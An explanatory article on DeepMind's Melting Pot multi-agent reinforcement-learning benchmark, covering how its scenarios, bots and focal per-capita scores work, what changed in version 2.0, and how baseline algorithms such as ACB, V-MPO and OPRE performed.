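# DeepMind's Melting Pot suite and the NeurIPS 2023 contest built on it

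## Why DeepMind built a test of how AI agents behave among strangers

Melting Pot is a set of multi-agent games and tests that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released in July 2021. An agent is a program that acts in a simulated world, and a multi-agent game has several agents acting at once. The suite measures how well a group of trained agents performs when some of the other players are agents it has never encountered, whose interests may partly conflict with its own. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), presented at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the design and the reasons for it.

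### The basic terms

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. At each step an agent receives an observation (in Melting Pot, a small image of its surroundings), takes an action and gets a reward, which is often zero. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible action given the agent's past observations and actions. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one full play of the game.

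Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, usually in a discounted form. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, write the quantity to maximize as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where π is the policy, r_t the reward at step t, T the last step, and γ a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Melting Pot's own scores drop the discount and use the plain total.

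An agent learning a multiplayer game needs other players to train with. The usual solution is self-play, which strictly means that the agent plays against its own policy. Leibo and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a group of separate agents that learn alongside each other in one game and meet no one else. Self-play is attractive because the other players stay at about the learner's level as it improves.

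Games also differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is another's loss, and in a game of pure common interest everyone shares the same reward. Most situations in life fall in between, and researchers call such games mixed-motive. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes them as settings where the agents' goals differ but are not mutually exclusive, so the agents would benefit from cooperating, but selfishness or some other obstacle hinders them.

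A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which selfish choices benefit each individual and hurt the group. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the following payoffs in his two computer tournaments of the 1980s, the second of which Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, have reconstructed:

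| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got if both had cooperated.

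The last term is zero-shot generalization, which means doing well in a situation that was not in training, without learning further during the test. In Melting Pot, the agent knows the map and the rules from training but has not met the other players.

### Agents that know only each other

A learning system overfits when it adapts so closely to the particulars of its training that it does badly on anything else. For agents that train together, those particulars include one another's habits. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to put a number on this. They ran the same two-player training several times, changing nothing except the seed of the random number generator. Then they compared the average return of pairs that had learned together, D, with that of pairs put together from separate runs, O.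 The proportional loss is

$$R_- = \frac{D - O}{D}$$

In a laser-tag game on a small, almost fully visible map, agents scored an average of 30.44 with partners from their own training run (D) and 20.03 with partners from other runs (O), a loss of 34.2%. On a larger map, where each agent saw less of its surroundings, the loss rose to 71.7%. All the runs used an identical training process, so these partners were about as mild a kind of stranger as possible.

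Cooking games have produced the same pattern many times. In Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soup. Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a model of human play, they did much worse than agents built to play with that model. A study with real people found a similar but weaker effect. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes such a failure in the simplest kitchen. When a human left plates on several counters, the trained agents stood still in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion, even though they were capable of every step needed to make more soup.

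More recent results show that choosing an agent by its training score can mean picking the one that works worse with strangers. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that in Overcooked, the standard algorithm MAPPO earned a return of about 18.5 with its own team but about 3.0 across ten unfamiliar partners. A rival learning rule, Disco103, earned 2.8 with its own team but about 10.0 with the unfamiliar partners.

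Agents do not always do worse with strangers, though. Lanctot and colleagues found almost no loss (0.3%) in a game where two agents gathered apples, presumably because neither needed to coordinate with the other. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), agents trained with a simple self-play algorithm did as well with new teammates as agents trained with a more elaborate scheme that rotated partners, at least in the one domain studied. In the simulated traffic of *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), agents from separate training runs drove about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. Those agents were all trained by the same method, however, so the result does not show how they would drive among humans. The loss seems to depend heavily on the game, which is a reason to measure it.

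In mixed-motive games, overfitting can also make agents easy to exploit. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on the group's average reward instead of each agent's own. In two of the games, versions of two algorithms trained this way scored about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but much worse among strangers. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could take advantage of them.

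### Letting other players supply the test

Image recognition researchers had long guarded against this kind of self-deception by training a system on one part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and scoring it on images it had never seen. Multi-agent research had no broadly accepted equivalent in 2021. Benchmarks existed for particular games, but they did not measure generalization, and Leibo and colleagues complained that the lack of a common protocol made it hard to compare algorithms fairly.

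Part of the obstacle was the work needed to build tests. Labelling another photograph takes little effort, but writing a new test world for a reinforcement learner is, in the paper's words, "akin to designing and implementing a new computer game". Researchers who study single agents have to do this work every time they want a new test.

For multi-agent research there is a way round it. Each player is part of the environment of all the others. Suppose that some players in an eight-player game have fixed policies. From the point of view of the rest, those players work like part of the rules of the world: they respond to what happens in a set way, and the rest must find a policy that does well given those responses. Replace them with players who behave differently and the task changes, though nobody has redrawn the map. A policy that worked well against the old set may be useless against the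 new one. Trained agents can therefore supply the tests, and reinforcement learning does much of the work that would otherwise fall to a game designer. The paper condenses this into a formula:

**Substrate + Background Population = Scenario**

The substrate is the game world without its players: the map, objects, rules and rewards. The background population is a group of agents, called bots, that the test's designers trained beforehand. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario, which is one test. The agents being tested are the focal population. Their developers can train them in the substrate as much as they like, but not with the bots, which serve the same purpose as ImageNet's unseen images.

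This reduced the work of building tests, since the first release got about 85 scenarios from 21 substrates. A person still has to decide how each bot should behave, find rewards that produce the behaviour and check the result, but anyone can then reuse the bot. Researchers were still doing so in October 2026. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) includes a test in which the partners are three official Melting Pot bots that were kept out of training.

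The design tests only half of the generalization problem, because it doesn't cover changes in the physical environment, such as weather and lighting. In the blog post that announced the suite, *Melting Pot* (2021), Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues distinguished these from changes in how other individuals behave, which they considered at least as important and much less studied.

Later work supports this distinction. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a foraging game in which two agents must meet at the same goal. Agents trained with a single arrangement of goals failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with varied partners. Agents trained by self-play across many arrangements coped with moved goals but did worse with a new partner. With new partners and new goal positions at once, they reached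 about half the score of agents trained for both. A good Melting Pot result is therefore evidence of little beyond how well agents handle unfamiliar co-players in a familiar environment.

### The fleet of self-driving cars

Leibo and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car company to explain what they want from a population of agents. Each of the company's cars will make its own decisions on the road. The company cannot know in advance what share of the traffic its cars will make up. They may be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars, or they may sell so well that they soon become the majority. Their share could change from one day to the next if a competitor recalled its cars or a government banned human driving.

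Traffic is also a social dilemma. Each car has an incentive to get its passenger to their destination as fast as possible, but when every car acts on that incentive, the resulting congestion slows everyone down.

From this example the paper draws three demands on the fleet, and on any population of agents:

1. Its members must perform well across a range of social situations in which individuals depend on one another.
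2. They must deal effectively with unfamiliar individuals, who may well be human.
3. They must pass a universalization test, which means giving a good answer to the question "what if everyone behaved like that?"

The first demand rules out a population that is good at only one sort of interaction. A fleet that has mastered racing for gaps may be very bad at merging. Self-play alone doesn't ensure that a population meets the second demand. Leibo and colleagues note that agents trained only with one another can be expected to do well in the tests only if behaviour similar to the bots' happened to arise during training.

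The universalization question is necessary because a policy that works well when few agents use it can fail when many do. A car that always pushes into the space other drivers leave does very well while such cars are rare, but a road full of them comes to a standstill. Trivedi and colleagues similarly note that one agent taking too much of a shared resource may do no harm, while many doing so at once can be disastrous. A developer who does not know how many copies of a policy will be running has to allow for both cases. However, universalization involves no strangers, so a developer could train for it directly. Leibo and colleagues concede this and keep the test to diagnose failures.

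### Earlier tests against unfamiliar players

The 2021 paper names several precursors to its idea of putting agents among strangers. The oldest is Axelrod's two tournaments, in which people submitted programs to play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against every other entry. The first drew 14 entries and the second 63. Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's last move, won both.

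Knight and colleagues restored the surviving code of the second tournament and ran it 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs. They also found that the original field had been especially favourable to it, and that several lesser-known entries did well against a more varied set of opponents. In any test of how agents do among strangers, including Melting Pot, the ranking likewise depends on which strangers the organizers, or chance, have assembled.

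Perez-Liebana, Kramer and colleagues (2019), in *The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition*, applied the tournament format to learning agents. Their contest used three games in Minecraft. The organizers kept the final versions of the tasks secret until the deadline, and entries played one another in round-robin leagues, so that an agent overfitted to particular opponents would do worse.

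DeepMind had used unfamiliar players to check two of its best-known game-playing systems. Jaderberg and colleagues tested their Capture the Flag agents on new maps, with scripted bots and humans as both teammates and opponents. A team of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues tested their agents for the strategy game StarCraft II against "held-out validation agents", each trained to follow a specific human strategy (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Their main agents did better against these as training went on, which the researchers took as a sign of growing robustness.

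In both cases, the held-out players were used to test one system in one competitive game. The tournaments compared many entrants, but the opponents depended on who entered. Melting Pot's contribution was a reusable public benchmark with a fixed set of strangers, which includes competitive, cooperative and mixed-motive games and mainly measures generalization.

### Human-compatible and human-like AI

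*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), the report on the second version, gives the project a wider purpose. Agapiou and colleagues call research on AI capabilities "solipsistic" because it scores a system on perception or reasoning as if nobody else existed. Other researchers study AI's effects on society, including bias, loss of privacy and misinformation, but capability researchers may consult them only after building and deploying a system. Melting Pot's first aim, human-compatible AI, is to give capability researchers a test with other agents in it that they can use early. Agapiou and colleagues compare it to the simulated societies that some economists build, except that the individuals in Melting Pot learn. They do not offer it as a replacement for studying real deployments.

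The second aim is to build human-like AI. According to Agapiou and colleagues, human perception, memory, attention and planning are unremarkable for a mammal of our size, and people are distinguished by social abilities such as negotiating, keeping track of reputations, teaching one another and upholding norms. On this view, efforts to build human-like AI should work on those abilities, which AI research has neglected. The claim about planning in particular seems open to doubt, but the case for testing agents among strangers does not depend on it. The suite is called Melting Pot because mixing two populations in one game reminded its creators of people from many cultures immigrating to the same place.

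The suite's measurements fall short of both aims. The strangers in the tests are trained bots, not people, and the main score counts only the rewards of the agents under test. A group that did well at the bots' expense could therefore score highly. Leibo and colleagues proposed secondary measures of how the bots fare, for judging whether agents are fit for practical use.

DeepMind released the first version of Melting Pot in 2021 and version 2.0 in 2022. The contest followed in 2023 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

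## How a test scenario is built and scored

The 2021 protocol separates training from testing. Developers use a learning algorithm to train a focal population in a substrate for as long as they like. A tester then fills some of the player slots with focal agents and the rest with bots, runs the game without further learning, and records the focal agents' average reward. Clean Up, one of the suite's social dilemmas, is a convenient example.

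### The rules of Clean Up

Seven players share a map with an orchard and a river. A player gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, and apples grow more slowly as it rises, until past a certain level they stop growing. Players can clean the river, but only a short distance in front of them, so they have to leave the orchard to do it. They can also fire a beam ("zap") that takes any player it hits out of play for 50 steps. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

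*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game in a five-player version, in which each episode starts with the river just too dirty for apples to grow. No one can eat until a player cleans it. Once a few players are cleaning, the others earn more by staying in the orchard, but if everyone stays there, nobody earns anything. To check that this was a real dilemma, Hughes and colleagues trained agents that could not clean alongside agents with a small extra incentive to cooperate, and compared what each kind earned as the mix changed.

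(Leibo and colleagues write that apples grow at a rate "inversely related to the cleanliness" of the river. This must be a slip, since their next sentences have pollution stopping the growth.)

### A substrate in formal terms

Leibo and colleagues define a substrate as a partially observable general-sum Markov game. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state of the game and the players' actions, not on how the game got there. "General-sum" means that the players' rewards need not cancel out. "Partially observable" means that each player sees only part of the map. In Clean Up, a player sees nine rows of squares ahead, one behind and five columns to either side, so an agent picking apples may be unable to see who is at the river.

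A game $\mathcal{M}$ with $N$ players has these parts:

- a finite set of states $\mathcal{S}$, where a state of Clean Up would include the position of every player, apple and patch of pollution;
- a set of observations $\mathcal{X}$, and a function $\mathcal{O}(s,i)$ that gives what player $i$ sees in state $s$;
- a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, such as moving, turning, cleaning and zapping;
- a transition function $\mathcal{T}$, which gives the probability of each possible next state once all $N$ players have acted;
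- a reward function $\mathcal{R}$, which gives each player its own reward.

Nobody tells the agents these rules, so they have to discover them by exploring during training.

The tester freezes the policy during the test, so the agent cannot learn, but it can still respond to unfamiliar bots because its policy takes into account what has happened so far in the episode. For example, an agent might see that the bots are cleaning and go off to eat, if training has already taught it to respond this way.

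### From a trained population to a score

In the paper's notation, a learning algorithm $F$ takes the substrate $\mathcal{M}$ and returns a focal population $f$, a probability distribution over policies. For their own experiments, Leibo and colleagues trained as many agents as the game had players, for a billion steps each, and gave each agent equal probability in $f$.

The protocol hardly restricts training. Developers may even let agents see one another's observations and rewards while they learn, but agents don't have this information in the test, so a policy that depends on it will do badly.

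The designer of a scenario supplies the background population $g$, which is also a distribution over policies, and a configuration $\mathbf{c} = (c_1, \ldots, c_N)$. Here $c_i$ is 1 if a focal agent fills slot $i$ and 0 if a bot does. With $m$ focal slots, the score is

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\left[\frac{c_1 R_1(\boldsymbol{\pi}) + \cdots + c_N R_N(\boldsymbol{\pi})}{m}\right]$$

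The tester draws a policy for each slot, from $f$ for focal slots and from $g$ for bot slots, to form the line-up $\boldsymbol{\pi} = (\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_N)$. $R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi})$ is player $i$'s expected total reward over an episode with that line-up, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the line-ups the tester might draw. Multiplying by $c_i$ drops the bots from the sum, and dividing by $m$ gives the average per focal agent, called the focal per-capita return.

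Here is an example with invented numbers. Five focal agents play Clean Up with two bots. The focal agents earn 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20, a total of 200, so the score is 200 / 5 = 40. The bots earn 100 each, but this does not affect the score.

### Why a fixed division of labour does badly

The tester draws each slot's policy independently. Leibo and colleagues chose this method to penalize populations whose members can each do only one job.

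Suppose that training has produced two agents that always clean and five that always eat. All seven together do well. But at test time the same agent can fill several slots and another may fill none. With five focal slots, the chance of drawing no cleaner is (5/7)⁵, or about 19%. The chance of drawing fewer than two is about 56%, and according to Leibo and colleagues a single cleaner cannot keep the apples growing quickly. So this population would fail in more than half of its episodes unless the bots helped.

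Agents can still divide the work if they do so during the episode, each taking whatever job the others have left undone. A population of specialists can also perform adequately if it has plenty of each kind.

The penalty makes sense for cases like the fleet of self-driving cars, whose maker cannot choose which cars meet at a junction, but it seems too harsh for a developer who can decide exactly which agents work together. Version 2.0 partly addressed such cases by letting players have different roles.

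### Resident, visitor and universalization modes

In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the bots, and the scenario tests whether the focal agents can keep cooperating despite a few outsiders. One Clean Up scenario puts four focal agents with three bots that eat and never clean. A group that relied on particular members to do the cleaning is unlikely to do well here.

Another resident scenario also has five focal agents and two bots. These bots clean only while at least two other players are cleaning, so two focal agents have to start. Once both bots have joined in, one focal agent can go back to the orchard, because each bot still has two others cleaning alongside it. If the second focal agent also leaves, the bots stop, and two focal agents must return to the river to restart them.

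In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal agents, who usually have to adapt to the bots' conventions. In one scenario, three focal agents join four bots that alternate between cleaning for 250 steps and eating for 250. The focal agents do best by eating while the bots clean and cleaning while the bots eat. A variant in which the bots eat first exposes agents that cooperate until someone else fails to, then never cooperate again. Such agents would take the bots for free riders and retaliate at once.

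Fitting in with other players can also mean giving up a preference. In Allelopathic Harvest, a game for sixteen players, berries ripen faster the more of them share a colour. In one scenario, four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that persistently plant green. If the focal agents keep planting red, they make everyone worse off, including themselves.

A visiting focal agent can sometimes score highest by exploiting the bots. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, players walk around and collect their choices as objects. One scenario places a single focal agent among seven bots that nearly always cooperate. Leibo and colleagues write that a rational visitor should exploit them, so a high score in this scenario is evidence of skill at doing so. Two cooperators get 3 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting against a cooperator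 therefore earns the focal agent 1 more than cooperating would, but cuts the pair's total from 6 to 4.

Some scenarios split the slots evenly and belong to neither mode.

Universalization mode has no bots. The tester draws one policy from the focal population and puts a copy of it in every slot. In Clean Up, seven copies of a policy that only eats or only cleans earn nothing, because the group needs both cleaning and eating to earn a reward. A more flexible policy can still do well, since each copy sees its own surroundings and can take up a different job.

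The universalization mode can reveal specialization that the other tests miss. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, players must keep two cycles of reactions running. Agents trained with OPRE, an algorithm designed for multi-agent games, earned 237.9 each in training, between about 139 and 178 in the four scenarios with bots, and 1.5 under universalization. Leibo and colleagues conclude that some of the agents had learned specialized policies that relied on others behaving a particular way. In Clean Up, agents trained with the prosocial variant of another algorithm, V-MPO, earned 188.6 in training and 13.5 under universalization. The report on version 2.0 nevertheless defines only the resident and visitor modes.

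### What the score leaves out

Suppose the focal agents in the invented game of Clean Up start zapping any bot that enters the orchard, and the bots' average falls from 100 apples to 20. The focal agents get some of the apples the bots would have eaten, but they spend time chasing and aiming that they could have spent cleaning.

| | Average per focal agent (the score) | Average per bot | Total for all seven |
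|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 100 | 400 |
| After | 45 | 20 | 265 |

The score has gone up, although the seven players together have lost a third of their reward.

The average per bot is the background per-capita return. Leibo and colleagues propose it as a secondary measure, since harm to the bots may indicate how the agents would affect people. They also propose measuring how equally the bots share their rewards. For $n$ bots with returns $r_1, \ldots, r_n$, their equality measure is

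$$Q = 1 - \frac{1}{nW}\sum_{i<j} |r_i^+ - r_j^+|$$

where $r_i^+$ is the bot's return, or 0 if the return is negative, and $W$ is the total of these values for all the bots. The sum adds up the differences between every pair of bots. The quantity subtracted from 1 is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If the two bots in the example earn 20 each, $Q$ is 1. If one earns 40 and the other nothing, $Q$ is 0.5. (The paper gives 0 as the value when only one bot earns anything, but the formula gives $1/n$, which is close to 0 only when there are many bots.)

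The main score does not depend on how the focal agents share their rewards either. Five agents with 40 each would score the same as the five in the example, who earned between 20 and 60. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge this in their notes on a harvesting game where an agent can occupy a room full of apples and keep the others out. Agents could take turns in the rooms instead, but the score would not really reward this because it is "insensitive to the distribution of rewards over players".

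Total reward would have shown the damage in the Clean Up example. Agapiou and colleagues rejected it as the main score because they wanted one measure for the whole suite, and total reward is always zero in a zero-sum game. Leibo and colleagues add that the main purpose is to compare algorithms, which requires a rigorous, easily interpreted number. The point about zero-sum games is correct, but it applies only to the purely competitive scenarios, and Agapiou and colleagues say that a clear majority of the suite's scenarios have mixed incentives. Total reward could have served as a second headline number for every scenario that is not purely competitive.

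However, total reward also misses some things. The equality measure comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), in which Perolat, Beattie and colleagues studied agents in an orchard where a patch never regrows once the players have picked it bare. At first the agents learned to harvest so fast that they destroyed the orchard. Later the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because the agents had learned to zap one another out of the game, which left fewer of them picking at any one time. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can adequately describe a system with mixed incentives. They tracked four: total reward, equality, how late in the episode the rewards came, and how little time the agents spent zapped out.

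Leibo and colleagues tested their two secondary measures on the 2021 agents. They left out the zero-sum games and the resident scenarios, which have few bots to average over. On average, the bots earned more alongside prosocial variants. The main exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where those variants had not learned the task and so made poor partners. The prosocial variants usually did not reduce equality among the bots. The secondary measures did not count toward an algorithm's score, though, and in the 2023 contest Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the bots with low rewards.

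### How designers make the bots

The game engine reports events, such as one player zapping another or eating an apple, and a bot's designer can attach a reward to any of them. The bots for Capture the Flag, for example, got 1 point for zapping an opponent, 2 for zapping an opponent who was carrying the flag, 3 for returning a dropped flag to base, 5 for picking up the opposing team's flag and 25 for capturing it. This makes learning much easier for bots than for focal agents, which have to learn from the image on their screen and the game's real rewards.

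Some behaviour is too complicated for a single set of rewards. For these cases Leibo and colleagues built "puppets". A puppet is a neural network that takes a goal as an extra input, where each goal corresponds to an event in the game. During training the goal switches at random intervals, and the puppet earns a reward for following whichever goal is current. The network contains several basic policies $\pi_z$, and it mixes them according to the goal:

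$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_z \alpha_z\, \pi_z(a \mid x)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $x$ is what the puppet observes, and the weights $\alpha_z$ depend on the goal. The network learns which mixture suits each goal.

The designer then writes a short script that sets the goals during the game, in the form "if this event happens, run that behaviour". The Clean Up bot that cleans only when other players are cleaning is a puppet. It learned to clean and eat in training, but a person wrote the rule for switching between the two.

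Bots also have to handle unfamiliar focal agents, so designers train each bot alongside a variety of others, including some that learn from the game's ordinary rewards and are likely to behave much like focal agents. These training partners do not usually appear in the finished scenario.

The designer then tests the candidate bot in 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, usually some that it trained with and some that it did not, and rejects it if it fails to do what its rewards were meant to teach. This check can show that a bot behaves as intended among other bots, but not how it will behave with a focal population trained years later.

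Because a person specifies every bot, a scenario can test agents only with the kinds of stranger that its designers thought of and managed to build. Designers have sometimes found ways to build strangers that existing methods could not produce. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, two agents have to guard the two entrances to a room of apples and trust each other not to overharvest. Agents of the time rarely learned such trust, so Leibo and colleagues penalized the bots in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. The bots came to treat the line as a wall, and each one guarded its own entrance and picked apples only on its own side. Such a bot would look like a trustworthy partner to a focal agent.

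The 2021 Clean Up scenarios include bots that nearly always clean, bots that never clean, bots that take turns and bots that clean if enough others do. None of the descriptions, in 2021 or in version 2.0, includes a bot that zaps players for failing to clean. The beam makes such punishment possible, and Hughes and colleagues consider costly punishment critically important to how people handle such dilemmas. A focal population could therefore do well in every Clean Up scenario without meeting a bot built to punish free riders.

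## What changed in Melting Pot 2.0 and how standard algorithms scored

Scores from Melting Pot's two main versions are not comparable with each other. According to Google DeepMind's *Changelog*, version 2.0 replaced every substrate, bot and scenario from the first version.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 16 July 2021 | 25 November 2022 |
| Substrates | 21 | over 50 |
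| Scenarios | about 85 | over 250 |
| Training runs per algorithm on each substrate | 1 | 3 |
| Average ranking, best first | V-MPO, OPRE, A3C | ACB (the renamed A3C), V-MPO, OPRE |

Many games kept their names, but their details changed. In Clean Up, the turn-taking bots now switch between cleaning and eating every 200 steps instead of every 250. Collaborative Cooking had two kitchens in 2021 and has seven in version 2.0, five of them taken from the Overcooked study by Carroll and colleagues.

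Other games are new, including Boat Race, in which six players pair off to row across a river eight times in a row. If both rowers paddle, the boat moves one place every three steps. A rower can also flail, which has a 10% chance of moving the boat at each step whatever the partner does. Someone who paddles while the partner flails loses 0.5, so paddling is worthwhile only with a reliable partner. In one scenario, one focal agent joins four bots that flail and one that paddles, and has to find the paddler.

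Smaller releases also affected results. Until October 2021 the bots received incorrect information about the current step, and until August 2022 puppets in the same scenario shared their internal state by mistake. A 2024 release added the contest's scenarios, two of which later needed correcting. Anyone comparing scores therefore needs to know exactly which release produced them.

### Players with different roles

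Version 1.0 fully supported only symmetric games, in which all players have the same kinds of observation and the same actions. Version 2.0 gives each player a role, which can change its observations, actions or preferences. In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, eight players normally prefer red berries and eight prefer green. A player gets a reward of 2 for a berry of its preferred colour and 1 for any other.

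A developer can generate a game for any list of roles $(r_1, \ldots, r_N)$ that the substrate allows and train agents for each role. The focal population is now $f(\cdot \mid r)$, a separate distribution over policies for each role $r$. At test time, the tester fills each focal slot with an agent trained for that slot's role. Developers don't know which mixture of roles a scenario will use, so their agents may face an unfamiliar mixture as well as unfamiliar bots.

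Roles allow some specialization, since a developer can train one agent to play a red-lover and another to play a green-lover. But the tester still draws agents independently within a role, so a population in which one red-lover always plants and another always eats would have the same trouble as the fixed cleaners and eaters in Clean Up.

Melting Pot 2.0 seems to have dropped universalization mode. The mode is absent from the protocol that Agapiou and colleagues describe and from the project's GitHub page, where Leibo and colleagues list only the first two of their three original demands and give no reason for the omission. Roles may be part of the reason, because a policy built for one role's observations and actions may not work in another role. Researchers can still run the test in symmetric games, since it needs no bots.

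### From raw scores to normalised scores

A raw score of 40 might be excellent in one game and terrible in another. To put scenarios on a common scale, both reports use

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{x - x_{\text{worst}}}{x_{\text{best}} - x_{\text{worst}}}$$

where $x$ is an algorithm's raw score in a scenario, and $x_{\text{worst}}$ and $x_{\text{best}}$ are the lowest and highest raw scores in the comparison. If the worst is 10 and the best is 50, a raw score of 40 becomes (40 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.75.

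Two kinds of agent are meant to set the ends of the scale. A random agent ignores what it sees and picks every action with equal probability, which gives a rough lower bound. An exploiter trains directly on one test scenario, including its bots, for up to a billion steps, which gives a rough upper bound. Exploiters don't play perfectly, so a later algorithm can score above 1. Entries to the 2023 contest did so on average in the data from *Beyond the high score* (2025).

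### The 2021 experiment

Leibo and colleagues compared three algorithms, using image-processing and memory networks of the same size for each:

- A3C, a well-established general method, learns to estimate future reward and makes an action more likely when it turns out better than estimated.
- V-MPO, then among the best methods on many single-agent benchmarks, also favours actions that beat the estimate, but limits how far each update can change the policy.
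- OPRE, designed for multi-agent games, has an upper level that picks a strategy in response to the other players and a lower level that carries it out.

DeepMind trained each algorithm once on every substrate, for a billion steps per agent. It also trained prosocial variants, which receive the group's average reward instead of their own. It left these out of zero-sum games, where that average is always zero.

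V-MPO scored highest on average, followed by OPRE and A3C. Its lead came largely from competitive games such as King of the Hill, while the three did about equally well in mixed-motive games. There was only one training run per game, so some of the smaller differences may be due to luck.

None of the algorithms learned Collaborative Cooking. Their scores were no better than random even in training, so they had no skill to carry over to new partners. Agapiou and colleagues also got very low scores in 2022. They explain that agents exploring together find the task very hard to discover without extra rewards during training. They left out such rewards, which most earlier researchers had supplied, to treat all games alike.

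The prosocial variants scored lower overall than the selfish versions. An agent that receives the group's average reward is also rewarded for other agents' work, so it has trouble learning which of its own actions helped and may even learn to do nothing.

Some prosocial agents, such as A3C and OPRE in Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, did well among themselves but were exploited by defectors in the tests. In Stag Hunt, cooperating earns the highest reward if the other player cooperates too, but is risky because they might not. In Bach or Stravinsky, both players gain by making the same choice but prefer different ones.

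In Clean Up, by contrast, only the prosocial variants did significantly better than random, presumably because a selfish agent gets no direct reward for leaving the orchard to clean. Leibo and colleagues conclude that to do well across the suite, an agent would have to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

### The 2022 experiment

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison on the new scenarios, with three training runs per substrate. They renamed A3C to ACB (Actor-Critic Baseline) because their version had become very different from the original A3C. ACB now ranked first, V-MPO second and OPRE third.

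Melting Pot 2.0 attributes ACB's rise mainly to PopArt, a component that rescales an agent's estimates of future reward so that the same training settings work in games with very different rewards. Only V-MPO had PopArt in 2021, but all three algorithms had it in 2022, which removed V-MPO's advantage.

This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it, because the scenarios, hardware and training settings had also changed and nobody ran ACB without PopArt for comparison. PopArt alone also cannot explain why OPRE fell to last place, since OPRE gained it too. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that PopArt may have helped OPRE less, or that the new scenarios may be harder for OPRE. They also point out that their OPRE averaged its information about all the other players, which probably limited it in large groups.

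"Melting Pot 2.0" warns against reading the results as "a definitive statement" on any particular algorithm. The algorithms had not each been carefully tuned, and the paper offers their scores as a rough indication of what off-the-shelf methods could do. The scores are now best treated as a historical record of lightly tuned algorithms from 2021 and 2022.

The prosocial variants again did worse overall, and again only they clearly beat random play in Clean Up. But they also did best in several other games, including Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest. In the 2021 Stag Hunt results, two of the three prosocial variants had overfitted to their training partners. Both the algorithms and the bots changed between the two evaluations, so neither result shows whether prosocial training is good or bad for Stag Hunt in general.

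### Where normalised scores mislead

In 16 of the version 2.0 scenarios, an exploiter trained with ACB did no better than a random agent. For five of these, all in Running With Scissors (a rock-paper-scissors game), Agapiou and colleagues used an exploiter trained with OPRE instead, which did well. In the other 11, the exploiter's score, meant as the upper bound, was no higher than the random agent's score, which served as the lower bound.

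Leibo and colleagues saw exploiters fail in 2021 and identified two causes. The first is that some bots are such strong opponents that a beginner never wins enough to learn from. Ordinary training avoids this problem because an agent's opponents also start as beginners and improve along with it. The second is that exploiters are selfish, which makes them fail in games such as Clean Up, where a group of them learns not to clean and then nobody eats. Exploiters that shared their rewards might give a better upper bound in such games.

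When the exploiter fails, the best algorithm tested sets the top of the scale. Suppose the random agent and the exploiter both earn 5, the best algorithm earns 8, and a group that cooperated well could earn 100. The best algorithm would get a normalised score of 1, although it barely improved on random play.

The lower bound can fail as well. In one set of Collaborative Cooking scenarios, the random agent scored higher than every trained agent. This happened because the bots were competent cooks, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered.

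Coins is the clearest case of a good score without cooperation. Two players collect coins, each in one player's colour. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin was theirs. Half the coins taken by a player who ignores colour belong to the other player, so each coin adds 1 to the taker's score and lowers the other's by an average of 1. If both players ignore colour and collect equally many coins, they end up near zero, whereas both would get large positive scores by taking only their own colour.

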